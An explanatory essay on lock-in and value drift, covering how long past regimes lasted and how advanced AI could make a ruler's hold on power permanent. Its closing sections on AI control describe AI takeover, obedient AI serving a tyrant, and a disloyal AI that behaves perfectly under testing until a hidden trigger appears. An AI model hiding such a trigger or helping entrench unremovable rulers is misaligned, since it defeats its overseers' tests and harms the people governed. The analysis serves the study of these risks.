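# Lock-in and rulers whose values become alien to the people they govern

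## What are lock-in and value drift, and how can they occur together?

In writing about the long-term future, lock-in means that an important feature of society becomes more or less permanent, and value drift means that what people want changes over time. Together they could produce a ruler whom nobody can remove and whose aims in a century nobody can predict. Such a ruler might take power with familiar, even decent intentions. The people who accepted the ruler would know roughly what to expect for the first ten years, but they could only guess about the hundredth year, when their opinion would no longer make a difference.

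So far no ruler has had that kind of security. Rulers die, face rivals at home and abroad, and depend on a winning coalition, the people whose support they need to stay in power. The worry is that advanced artificial intelligence could remove those limits, chiefly because machines that obey and do not age could replace the people rulers depend on.

### Power, AI and alignment

Concentrated power is control over a society's main decisions and means of force by one person or a small group. It comes in degrees. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the most extreme case, in which a handful of people make all of the important decisions about the future. Nobody is close to that today. Over two billion people live in electoral democracies, no company earns as much as 1% of world output, and even the most powerful government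 doesn't decide everything that matters.

This is partly because power has several sources. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2026 overview with the same title as Hadshar's, follows the sociologist Michael Mann in dividing power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. People can convert one kind into another, as when a businessman funds a politician, but the four usually stay surprisingly separate. For example, a powerful FBI official may struggle to become rich or famous. Power is fully concentrated only when the same person or group holds most of the four kinds.

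Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, and a misaligned system pursues other goals. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so much of the research aims only to make AI behave as intended.

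Alignment does not guarantee that the intentions an AI follows are good, since an AI that perfectly obeys a tyrant is aligned. Writers on the subject therefore distinguish AI takeover, in which AI systems seize lasting control for their own goals, from human takeover, in which a person or small group seizes it, usually with the help of obedient AI.

### Three accounts of lock-in

The word "lock-in" suggests a state that a society can enter but cannot leave. Later writers quote the philosopher Toby Ord as defining it in roughly that way, with key aspects of civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. In *The precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's future, Ord (2020) sorts catastrophes by what they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck "in a terrible form, with little or no value".

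Suppose a world dictator bans all criticism and keeps the ban for a thousand years. His subjects cannot lift it, and although he could at any time, he never wants to. If lock-in requires that change be nearly impossible for everyone, then this society is not locked in, which seems absurd. The philosopher William MacAskill makes this point in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks rulers who could change course but won't are among the central cases that people want the term to cover.

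Fixing Ord's wording by asking only what the subjects can change is difficult, as Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). A definition based on ability has to specify who has which options, and some future beings may come into existence with a built-in dislike of certain changes. It is hard to say whether a population designed to love the regime has the option of overthrowing it. Finnveden and his co-authors prefer a definition that avoids this question.

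Under one definition, a feature of the long-term future locks in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial chance afterwards. Suppose twenty factions each have a 5% chance of ruling in the year 3000, and after some event one family has a 97% chance. Who rules has then locked in, even if the family could step down.

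By these probabilities, Finnveden and colleagues mean the forecasts of a hypothetical, extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but must still treat the weather and the DNA of future people as random. A person can therefore say that a regime has an even chance of being very stable, meaning that they don't know whether such an observer would expect it to last.

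The definition is broad enough to include human extinction. It also includes the point at which independent groups have sent settlers in so many directions across space that coordination among them becomes permanently infeasible. Lock-in can also be good, as with a lasting guarantee of basic rights. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges a weakness in the definition, which does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current best guess from the settled views of a thoughtful society that would still change its mind if it found a reason to.

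MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows of, but he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", because "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction have no sharp thresholds and lock-in is therefore just a large amount of predictable path-dependence. An effect qualifies if it could easily have failed to happen, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is. His example is a contest between the United States and China to dominate the world after the arrival of aligned superintelligence. The winner's system of government might change so dramatically over the centuries that no particular regime persists, but which country won could still matter enormously and for ever.

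The last two accounts differ mostly in vocabulary. The difference between whether someone can change a feature of the future and how likely it is to change matters more. For permanent rulers, likelihood is the better guide, because people living under a ban gain nothing from the fact that the man who imposed it could repeal it if he is very unlikely to do so. So lock-in is best understood as an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is much less uncertain and very unlikely to change. Requiring that the feature be very unlikely to change is slightly stricter than the definition used by Finnveden and his co-authors, which allows a feature to keep changing for centuries as long as its eventual outcome is predictable.

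"Lock-in" has other meanings, including two that don't require a ruler. Social scientists use it for choices that become hard to reverse because of sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) explains, and they don't usually mean that this lasts for millions of years. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses it for the entrenchment of confident false beliefs across a population through feedback between people and the language models they consult.

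### Why permanence and drift are compatible

Value drift is change over time in what a person, group or institution wants, which its earlier self did not choose and might not endorse. People can become wiser or worse as their values drift, and Seth Herd argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI* (artificial superintelligence) that a ruler with near-perfect power and knowledge would tend to improve. Drift includes changes that nobody decided on, as well as those that come from reflecting on new facts, arguments and experience, which most people would welcome in themselves.

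Value drift sounds alarming partly because of how theorists model choice. The economist Robin Hanson, in the Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, notes that in the standard model people's beliefs change as they learn, while their values stay constant and anchor their decisions. In practice, hunger and the need for shelter have not changed, but laws and mission statements have, and people's values seem to shift within a lifetime as well as between generations. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that new experience can change people's values because humans seem to store them as heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, not as a separate list of goals that learning leaves untouched.

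A ruler can be locked in and still drift, because who rules can be locked in without their values being locked in. Holden Karnofsky's definition of lock-in, in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century*, gives as its examples "who is in power or which religions/ideologies are dominant", which are two different features. Power lock-in is lock-in of who rules, whatever they come to want, while value lock-in is lock-in of the values that powerful actors hold, whoever those actors are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) also treats the two separately, while noting that some of the same technologies would bring about both. The family with a 97% chance of ruling in the year 3000 has power lock-in, but it may be impossible to predict what the family will want by then.

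| | Rulers' values fixed | Rulers' values open |
|---|---|---|
| **Who rules is fixed** | Stalin uploads his mind in the 1950s and fills every important post with unchanging copies | A world dictator whom nobody can remove may later reflect, give up power or come to want something else entirely |
| **Who rules is open** | Offices change hands, but AGI enforces a founding constitution, or rulers design successors who share their values | Politics up to now: elections, successions and new generations bring in new people with new views |

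A copy of a human mind that kept learning would presumably keep drifting, as humans do. MacAskill's Stalin example therefore stays in the top left of the table only if someone stops the copies from changing or keeps restoring them to an earlier state.

His example for the bottom left is the American Founders, whose liberal values have lasted in recognisable form for over 250 years, though no person or party kept control of the government. If the United States reached superintelligence first and built those values into institutions that AGI enforces, the Founders would have shaped the very long-term future without ruling any of it.

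The top right combines permanence and drift, and a small difference in what the AI systems are loyal to is enough to put a society there. One goal that Finnveden and colleagues think an AI-run institution could preserve is always doing what some particular group of humans would have wanted. If the institution follows what those people wanted when they founded it, those values are fixed. If it follows whatever they want *now*, it is stable against everything except their own changes of mind, and if it obeys perfectly, it imposes every one of those changes on the people they govern.

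A society can also move from one cell to another. People may eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences, and MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who chooses unshakeable certainty, so that no later evidence could change his mind. A commenter on *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few*, a 2026 debate on the forum LessWrong, sees the same hazard for a ruler with a superintelligent servant. Before attempting any moral improvement, the ruler might rashly ask to be modified and so start on an irreversible path. The ruler's values would drift first and then become locked in at a point the ruler's younger self would never have chosen.

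### When the governed change and the ruler does not

A ruler whose values never change can still become alien to the people they govern if the people's values change. Hadshar asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Victorians or the Romans had become permanent policy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that powerful AI systems trained in the 1960s might have carried moral defects that many people at the time would not have seen as a problem. A government run on such values would have looked normal at first, but worse each decade as people's values changed.

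*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes systems built on the values of 2026 working against people's preferences by 2050, though this is a scenario, not a measurement. A wide gap between rulers' values and those of their people is easier to believe over longer periods. *The future of values* observes that if things simply continue as they have for thousands of years, our distant descendants' values will be as strange to us as ours would be to our distant ancestors. An immortal ruler from our own time would be in the position of those ancestors while still governing the descendants.

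A ruler could also close the gap in values by changing the people they govern. MacAskill thinks the population of a dictatorship after AGI would probably endorse its leader, because the regime would have designed most people to do so and would then have no need to watch them. This makes it harder to judge whether a ruler's values are alien to the people. If people have been made to want what the ruler wants, we learn very little from their approval, and more from asking what they would have thought if nobody had tampered with them.

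### Indifferent, hostile and strange rulers

A ruler has alien values if they care little or nothing about the people they govern, wish them harm, or pursue things those people would find worthless. A single ruler might do all three, but each leads to a different kind of life for the governed.

An indifferent ruler treats the governed well only while it is convenient. They might still live well for a long time. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a post on LessWrong, points out that in a very rich future, looking after everyone might cost about a millionth of one person's wealth, so a ruler who refused would have to be remarkably callous or have a motive that competed with the wish to help. That is a fair reason for hope, but it assumes that the ruler cares at least a little and continues to care. Hadshar replies in effect that a secure ruler has no incentive to keep promoting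 other people's interests once they get in the way, and suffers no consequences for dropping them. One commenter in the LessWrong debate expects that mildly kind dictators could "experience value drift and get tired of the dirty masses". Dictators like this would neglect the governed, then dispossess them when another use arose for the land or the energy.

A hostile ruler would be worse than an indifferent one. A wealthy ruler who is only indifferent can treat people well at little cost, but one who enjoys cruelty can just as easily afford to hurt them. MacAskill mentions a dictator who tortures enemies for entertainment. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* adds the possibility of brain implants that enslave the mind, with each perfectly loyal servant making it easier to seize and convert the next person. The governed would lose even the ability to dissent privately, which subjects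 of past tyrants could keep. If the same technology also ended ageing, their enslavement might continue indefinitely.

A ruler can have strange values without being cold or cruel. The zealot who has made his own faith unshakeable may love his subjects and want them all to live by it for ever. Commenters in the LessWrong debate suggest that an AI adviser could just as easily lead its master to Confucianism, Scientology or an ideology the AI had composed itself. One of them compares the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never has to grow up. The ruler's subjects might be healthy, safe and even well liked, but they and their descendants would spend their lives serving a purpose that seems pointless to them, with no room for the ways of living they would have chosen.

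Some losses would occur even if the ruler's values were not alien. Hadshar argues that even under a benevolent dictator, nearly everyone would lose any political say, and fewer values and ways of life would survive into the future. Subjects who shared all of the ruler's aims would still have no recourse if the ruler's aims later diverged from theirs.

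## How long has concentrated power lasted in the past, and what ended it?

Most modern dictatorships have ended within a generation, and few states of any kind have lasted more than a few centuries. The figures depend on whether one counts rulers, regimes or states. A regime is a ruling group together with its rules for choosing leaders and making decisions, so it can continue under a new ruler. A state is an independent country, which may pass through many regimes. How long a regime's values last is a separate question, because they can outlive the regime or vanish while the same party or family stays in charge.

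### How long rulers, regimes and states last

The most useful modern figures come from *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014), which catalogues the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It counts a regime as ended when its opponents won an election and took office, when it was ousted by force and a different sort of group took over, or when the rulers themselves changed the rules on who could lead. By this method, the Iranian Revolution of 1979 ended a regime, even though another autocracy followed. Ayatollah Khomeini's death ten years later did not, because the same clerical elite kept choosing leaders in the same way.

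The median authoritarian regime lasted 14 years. The median was 8 years for military regimes and for personalist ones, where a single dictator controls policy and appointments. In any given year, about 13% of military regimes collapsed, compared with about 2% of monarchies. Individual rulers lasted about seven years on average before someone ousted them, and about half the time the regime survived their removal.

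A country can stay autocratic for much longer than any one of its autocratic regimes lasts. The median unbroken stretch without democracy lasted 23 or 28 years, depending on the definition of democracy. More than half of the regime collapses that Geddes and her co-authors recorded led to another autocracy, so the end of a dictatorship often did not give the people living under it a say in government.

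For earlier periods, Marten Scheffer and colleagues, in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), used survival analysis, a method borrowed from the study of human mortality. For each age, they calculated what share of the states that reached it ended soon afterwards. The sample covered 324 premodern states across five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, which is why so few people live past 100. A state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries but then levelled off, and a few states lasted for millennia.

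*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* describes an earlier study of 42 ancient empires, which found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. That study left out every empire after 600 CE. Scheffer's team had a much larger sample, and Resilience reports that a second database, covering 291 societies, gave a similar result to the first, so the rise in risk with age looks real.

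The long-lived states are weak evidence that a particular family or doctrine could last for millennia. In the strictest version of the data, a state ends when it loses its sovereignty for more than 25 years, according to CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. Its rulers, religion and laws could all change many times before then.

### Four causes of instability

*AGI and Lock-in* gives four reasons governments have failed to last: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological or social changes that favour new values, and internal rebellion. The list isn't meant to be complete, and the causes overlap. For example, a lost war can lead to a coup, and a leader's death to a revolt.

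*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) gives a rough idea of how much each cause has mattered, and its record is the longest available. It covers more than 1,900 regimes, democratic and autocratic, between 1789 and 2016, and assigns a main cause to each breakdown. Coups by soldiers or other insiders were the most common cause. Changes that incumbents directed, such as turning a monarchy into a republic, were almost as common. War between states and foreign intervention each ended more regimes than popular uprisings did. The natural death of a leader was the least common cause listed.

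Djuve and her co-authors count even fairly small changes as the start of a new regime. Geddes and her co-authors treat the Iranian monarchy of 1925 to 1979 as one regime, but Djuve and her co-authors divide it at the invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. Their ranking of causes therefore includes many changes that left the same sort of people in charge.

Foreign intervention has come in waves, with peaks around the Napoleonic Wars and at the end of the Second World War. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their local allies destroyed it. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without conquering it. Japan's Tokugawa shogunate, which Djuve and colleagues date from 1615, kept the country largely closed to foreigners and almost eliminated guns. Isolation apparently did much to keep it in power for more than 250 years. An American fleet arrived in 1853, the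 government hurried to rearm, and by 1868 the shogunate was gone.

Rebellion from within matters most for the kinds of regime that concentrate power. Geddes and colleagues found that coercion, including coups, uprisings and invasions, ended more than 80% of the personalist dictatorships that fell and more than 60% of the dominant-party ones. *AGI and Lock-in* distinguishes rebellions that succeed because essential supporters join them or stand aside from those that could succeed even against united supporters. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) write in *After Putin* that even when protests remove a long-serving autocrat, the security forces usually decide the outcome by refusing to protect him or by removing him themselves. If obedient machines replaced those forces, such refusal could become impossible.

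Technological and social change is the hardest of the four to measure, because researchers record the event that ended a regime and not the decades that weakened it. Farming brought people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Neither change would appear in a table of coups and invasions, but the way breakdowns cluster offers some indirect evidence of slower causes. About 20% of the world's regimes broke down in 1848 and almost as many in the years just after each world war, compared with between 1% and 5% a year from 1880 to the First World War. Djuve and her co-authors also found that poor countries and countries with slow or negative growth were more likely to lose their regimes. Something was making many governments fragile at once, whatever event ended each one. Scheffer's team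 makes a similar point about premodern states, where droughts and conquests are easy to see but the earlier loss of resilience may matter as much.

### Would rulers who never aged last much longer?

Curing ageing might do little to prolong regimes if a leader's natural death almost never ends one. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg reached roughly this view after looking at the records of individual rulers. *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports his estimate that eliminating ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's roughly 12 years in power.

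Sandberg used a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate how much factors such as age raise or lower a ruler's chance of losing power at any point in his tenure. The estimated effect of age can then be removed to predict how long the same rulers would have lasted without aging. A new dictator faces a high risk because he has many enemies. The risk falls as he gets rid of them, then slowly rises again, partly because he is getting older. But Sandberg thinks few dictators die at home in bed and most fall to the dangerous people around them, who would still be there if nobody aged.

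The economist Bryan Caplan is much more worried. He had told the same podcast that an unageing Stalin would have an 80% chance of still ruling Russia. Over the 65 years from Stalin's death to the interview, that implies about a 0.34% chance of losing power each year. Monarchs in the modern data lost power at about 5% a year, leaving out natural deaths and foreign invasions, and at that rate a ruler would have less than a 4% chance of lasting 65 years. Stalin's risk was probably well below that average, because he had killed most of his plausible rivals and because, as the political scientist Milan Svolik has found, insiders become less likely to remove a dictator the longer he rules. But for the 80% figure to be right, Stalin would have to be about fifteen times safer than those monarchs, for decades, in a country with nuclear-armed enemies. It is hard to see what evidence could support that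 much confidence.

Still, Sandberg's average may hide the cases that matter most. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied the 181 leaders who governed non-monarchical autocracies between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for twenty years or more, death in office was the most common way to leave, at 31%, ahead of protests at 24% and coups at 10%. Among personalist rulers who were also at least 65, half died in office. Ageing is often the only thing left that will remove a dictator who has outlasted his generals, though it makes no difference to one who is overthrown in his first few years.

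An average gain of four years could therefore mean sixteen more years for a quarter of dictators and none for the rest. The share who would gain may also be changing. Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Better medicine or better methods of holding on to power might explain the rise. Either way, estimates based on the younger dictators of the past could understate the effect of ending ageing now.

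When a long-serving ruler dies, the regime usually survives him. In Meduza's *a very grim portrait* (2023), Frantz estimated that even personalist dictatorships, the type most easily shaken by a leader's death, survive it about 80% of the time. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, reports that coups occurred within the same year in 6% of cases where a dictator died in office, against 32% where he left in some other way. The elite have good reason to agree quickly on a successor who will protect their privileges. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz therefore warn democrats not to expect much from the advanced age of many autocrats.

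Repression tends to ease in the five years after a long-serving autocrat leaves, most of all after a personalist one. Some of this may just be a return to normal, since such rulers tend to become more repressive towards the end of their rule. But a change of ruler can still alter how people live, even if the regime survives.

This is closer to what Caplan has in mind in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). According to *AGI and Lock-in*, he argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Sandberg estimated how long one person stays in office. Both could be right if new leaders changed the regime's goals without losing control of it.

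### The Soviet Union and China after Stalin and Mao

Caplan points out that totalitarian governments used far more brutality than they needed to stay in power, because they wanted to remake ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. If so, a successor who cared less about remaking people could drop much of the brutality and still rule.

Soviet policy changed repeatedly when one leader replaced another. Stalin died in March 1953, and within the month his police chief, Lavrenty Beria, though no liberal himself, had arranged an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. Beria's colleagues had him shot by the end of the year, but they went on dismantling the terror, and in 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin to a closed session of the party congress. Leonid Brezhnev then reversed much of the liberalisation. Brezhnev and his two elderly successors died in under three years,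 and Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985. His reforms ended with competitive elections and the break-up of the country.

The party stayed in power for almost four decades after Stalin died, but his way of ruling soon ended. Someone watching in 1953 could have predicted that the party would probably survive, but would have had little chance of predicting Gorbachev, because the changes after Stalin did not go steadily in one direction.

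The Communist Party has kept power in China to this day. Mao Zedong died in September 1976, and his successor, Hua Guofeng, arrested Mao's closest radical allies within a month. By the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, was the dominant figure. Deng brought in markets and gave up the constant campaigns of class struggle. According to Thomas Bernstein's chapter in *Why Communism Did Not Collapse*, he limited political reform to repairing institutions that Mao had damaged and adapting authoritarian rule to a modern economy. Deng shared Mao's belief in the party's monopoly on power and preserved that monopoly, but he dropped most of Mao's economic programme.

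Joseph Torigian, a historian of the Soviet Union and China, doubts the usual story that reformers defeated conservatives after Stalin and Mao died. In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, he argues that these successions were less a contest between visions of the future than a settling of scores. This is a serious objection to the view that succession works as a kind of debate about values. It weakens Caplan's argument less, because that argument depends only on Stalin and Mao having blocked change. Their deaths made possible policies that neither would have allowed, whoever won and for whatever reason. If anything, Torigian's account makes drift more worrying, because the values of the next government depended on who was better at intrigue.

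Caplan thinks that, in addition to succession, the sight of richer and happier societies abroad weakened Soviet rule by making party members lose faith in their own system. This would count as a mild form of foreign intervention. In a 2013 speech quoted in ChinaTalk's *Kotkin on China*, Xi Jinping said that an important reason the Soviet Union disintegrated was that the party had repudiated its own history, including Lenin and Stalin. A ruler who believes this has a reason to control what his successors think as well as who they are.

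### From Qin Legalism to Han Confucianism

The communist parties dropped much of their founders' programmes and stayed in power. In ancient China, by contrast, a doctrine lasted while one ruling family after another fell.

The state of Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BCE and governed according to Legalism, a school of thought that relied on strict laws, heavy punishments and reliable rewards to produce order, rather than on appeals to virtue. In 213 BCE, according to the later historian Sima Qian, the First Emperor ordered the burning of privately owned copies of the Confucian classics and the writings of other schools. He hoped his heirs would rule for ten thousand generations. He died in 210 BCE. In Sima Qian's account, two of his courtiers then forged an order for the eldest son to kill himself and put a younger, weaker son on the throne. Revolts broke out the next year, and the dynasty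 fell about 15 years after unifying China.

It isn't obvious which of the four causes to blame for the Qin's collapse. An old man's death created an opening, insiders exploited it badly, and a population exhausted by forced labour and harsh punishments then brought the dynasty down. Legalism had helped the Qin conquer everyone else, but it didn't give them the permanence their rulers wanted.

The Han dynasty replaced the Qin but kept much of its bureaucracy and legal code. The shift from Legalism to Confucianism took generations and was never complete. Official support for Confucian scholarship came mainly under Emperor Wu, who took the throne in 141 BCE, more than sixty years after the Qin fell. Even in the following century, Emperor Xuan scolded his heir for wanting to employ only Confucians, telling him that the Han had always mixed moral teaching with harsher methods.

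Confucianism then lasted far longer than any government that adopted it. Washington State University reports that Chinese dynasties lasted at most about 300 years, yet the examinations for government posts tested candidates on Confucian texts until 1905. New dynasties needed trained officials, who were mostly Confucians, so conquerors who might have preferred something else generally kept the system. Of these cases, this is the closest to value lock-in without power lock-in. The lock-in was loose, because Confucian teaching changed a great deal over two thousand years and at times competed with Buddhism and Daoism for the court's favour.

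### The Third Reich and North Korea

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, from 1933 until foreign armies defeated it in 1945. German opponents had tried to overthrow the regime themselves, most famously with a bomb in July 1944, but failed. Hitler was 56 when he killed himself, so ageing had little to do with the regime's end. The leadership had not become more moderate either, since it was still murdering Jews and other victims in the last months of the war.

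The Reich is weaker evidence that such regimes destroy themselves than people often claim, because we never saw how long it would have lasted at peace, or what would have happened when Hitler died. It may never have been able to stay at peace, since conquest was among its main aims, and a government that attacks all its neighbours takes on risks that a contented tyranny avoids. But the same government would not face those risks if it had no neighbours left to attack.

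Defeat removed Nazi values from power immediately, but many Germans still held them. In surveys by the American occupation authorities in 1945 and 1946, nearly half of the Germans in their zone agreed that National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out. These views mattered much less than before because the people who held them no longer had an army, and they faded over the following decades as a new generation grew up under a new constitution.

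The Kim family has ruled North Korea since the state was founded in 1948. Kim Il Sung led it until he died in 1994. His son Kim Jong Il ruled until his own death in 2011, and Kim Jong Il's son, Kim Jong Un, then took over. The regime survived the loss of its Soviet patron and a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Foreign intervention had helped save it earlier, when Chinese troops drove back the American-led forces in late 1950.

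Most autocrats avoid naming a successor because the chosen person could become a rival, as Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain, but a son with no following of his own is less of a threat. Family succession can still fail. In Egypt, Hosni Mubarak's apparent plan to hand power to his son Gamal angered the elite and helped bring Mubarak down in 2011. Kim Jong Un guarded against rivals within his family, and had his powerful uncle Jang Song-thaek executed in 2013.

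North Korea's official ideology has changed more than the Kim family's hold on power. The constitution dropped Marxism-Leninism in 1992 in favour of Juche, a home-grown doctrine of self-reliance, and a revision in 2009 removed the word "communism". In January 2024 Kim Jong Un abandoned peaceful reunification with the South, a goal that both his father and grandfather had professed for decades. Throughout these changes, a Kim has ruled and everyone else has had to be loyal to him. The country is the best existing example of fairly secure power combined with shifting aims, though the shifts are small compared with what a century or two might bring.

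The survival of North Korea's regime is less unusual than it looks. If the regime had faced the same 2% yearly risk of ending as a typical modern monarchy since 1948, it would have had about a one in five chance of lasting until now.

### How much safer would a permanent regime have to be?

The same calculation shows roughly how far past regimes were from permanence. If a regime has a constant chance *p* of ending each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2% a year, the chance of lasting 500 years is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000.

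| Yearly chance of ending | Time with an even chance of survival | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13%, as in modern military regimes | 5 years | About 1 in a million | Practically zero |
| 2%, as in modern monarchies | 34 years | 13% | About 1 in 24,000 |
| 0.14% | 500 years | 87% | 50% |
| 0.00007% | 1 million years | Over 99.99% | 99.97% |

A monarchy would need to become about fourteen times safer to have an even chance of lasting 500 years. It would need to become almost 30,000 times safer to have the same chance of lasting a million years, the sort of period that writers on lock-in have in mind.

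Dealing with one or two causes of instability would not be nearly enough. Suppose the 2% annual risk consists of four equal risks of 0.5%, one for each cause, although the real shares are certainly not equal. A regime that eliminated three of them would still have only an 8% chance of lasting 500 years. A cure for ageing would not stop a foreign army, and a loyal police force would not stop the ruler from dying. To last a million years, a regime would have to reduce every one of these risks to almost nothing and keep them there.

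This calculation assumes that all regimes face the same constant risk. If they don't, the average can hide a few that are permanent. Imagine a hundred regimes, of which 98 face a 5% risk of collapse each year and two are completely secure. The average risk in the first year is 4.9%, and a researcher might conclude that none of them will last long. As the fragile ones collapse, the average falls, even though no regime has become safer. After 65 years, about as long as the period that Geddes and colleagues cover, five or six regimes would probably be left. Two of them would be permanent and the others lucky, and nobody could tell from their ages which were which. Some of the levelling off in Scheffer's premodern states could likewise come from fragile states collapsing first.

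## How could advanced AI make a hold on power permanent?

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible for a regime to remove nearly everything that has ended regimes so far. The regime would store a detailed record of its goals, build AI systems to pursue them and defeat anyone who tried to interfere, and check those systems against saved copies. The three authors think such a regime could last for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

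Their argument requires AGI to exist, though not superintelligence, and the techniques for keeping it stable might arrive some time later. The institution also has to start with uncontested military and economic dominance. They mostly argue that such an institution is feasible rather than likely, and they accept that almost nobody might choose to build one with a goal its own founders could never revise.

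### Storing goals without loss

Rulers who wanted to control the distant future have mostly had to rely on writing. The Bible still has enormous influence, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it about technologies they never imagined, and they didn't record enough of their views for us to work out what they would have said. A stored mind could answer new questions. It might be a digital emulation of a founder's brain, or an AI that had spent years asking the founders about difficult cases.

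The stored mind would then have to survive as data. In a forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader asked how much extra space it would take to preserve a petabyte, about a million gigabytes, for a billion years. The person who replied assumed that each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping each day, a rate taken from ordinary computer memory. At that rate, a bit would have a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years unchanged.

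Suppose instead that the computer keeps three copies of every bit and resets all three each day to the majority value. An error becomes permanent only if two copies flip on the same day. About a million errors would still remain in the petabyte. With five copies, three would have to flip on the same day, and the whole petabyte would have about a 99.99% chance of surviving intact. Keeping all five copies in each of five places guards against fires and earthquakes and brings the total to 25 petabytes.

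Storing everything 25 times would be a serious burden, but a regime would need to do it only for a few crucial files, such as the minds that make its decisions. The calculation assumes that someone supplies electricity and replaces worn-out hardware for a billion years, so it holds only if the regime's other defences work.

Finnveden and his co-authors consider this part of the argument solid, and it needs the least new technology. Error correction is decades old, and developers already save and copy AI models exactly. But no model yet contains an accurate and complete record of anyone's values.

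Power lock-in requires storing much less information than value lock-in. "Do what this person says" is a short instruction, and if it is unclear, the AI can ask the person, as long as they are still alive.

### Building AI that shares those goals

A perfect record is useless unless the AI systems in charge act on it. They might be easier to trust in one way than human officials, who also want status, sex and their own survival. Developers could test an AI in thousands of simulated crises before giving it any power, and they might learn to read its thoughts directly. Still, *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that people know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling one another.

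A dominant regime would face an easier version of the alignment problem than today's companies do. It would need only human-level systems. The regime could ban competing AI, so its own systems could be slow and expensive, and its engineers could study them for as long as they liked. The AI's values wouldn't have to match the founder's perfectly either, since he might well prefer an AI that mostly shares them to a hundred generations of heirs who each get them slightly wrong.

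A ruler might want to emulate his own brain because the copy would start with his goals, but people want many things specifically for themselves. If Stalin mainly wanted to be in charge, each of his copies would want to be the one in charge, so MacAskill's imagined government of Stalins could have been as murderous as the original. Finnveden and colleagues expect new AI designs to arrive before brain emulation and to give their makers more control.

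They are less confident about alignment than about storage. They suspect people could solve alignment with enough time and effort, but they don't predict that people will. AI capabilities in late 2026 bear mainly on the assumption that AGI is possible. Models now work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Alignment has not kept pace. Researchers still understand little about the goals of today's systems, and a regime can't lock in goals that it has no way of confirming.

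Permanent human rule depends on solving alignment. If alignment fails and people build powerful AI anyway, *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that misaligned systems will end up ruling the world. One reader in the forum discussion saw a contradiction between fearing lock-in and fearing that alignment will fail, but these fears are about different futures.

### Checking AI against its earlier self

An aligned AI could still drift. Running a country requires constant learning, and learning could change an AI's values if they are mixed in with the rest of its thinking, as ours seem to be. Its goals also depend on its concepts. An AI told to protect the nation needs some idea of what a nation is, and a thousand years of events could alter that idea. Error correction can't prevent this drift, because it would come from a computer that is working correctly.

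The proposed remedy is to store the original AI and run a fresh copy for each new or especially important question. The copy has had no chance to drift, so it can work out what the original values imply. MacAskill, in Forethought, compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American Constitution means. AI systems with routine jobs could return periodically to a well-tested state. Those that need long experience could work under supervisors less exposed to whatever might corrupt them. The supervisors might not understand every decision, but they could block a disastrous one.

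A copy saved in 2050 and woken in 3050 would first have to learn a thousand years of history, and whoever prepared the briefing could steer its judgement. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore suggests briefing several copies in different ways, letting some advise on how to brief the others, and then having them all debate. This would make manipulation harder, but someone would still have to decide which facts any of them can see.

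The regime could also test its AI systems by staging emergencies. Testers at least as capable as the AI could recognize and remove clues that might reveal the test. But some situations are impossible to fake. For example, a disloyal AI could behave perfectly until someone showed it the factors of a particular enormous number. The AI could check the factors quickly, but the testers would have no practical way of finding them. To catch such an AI, the regime would have to detect its plan by examining its internal workings.

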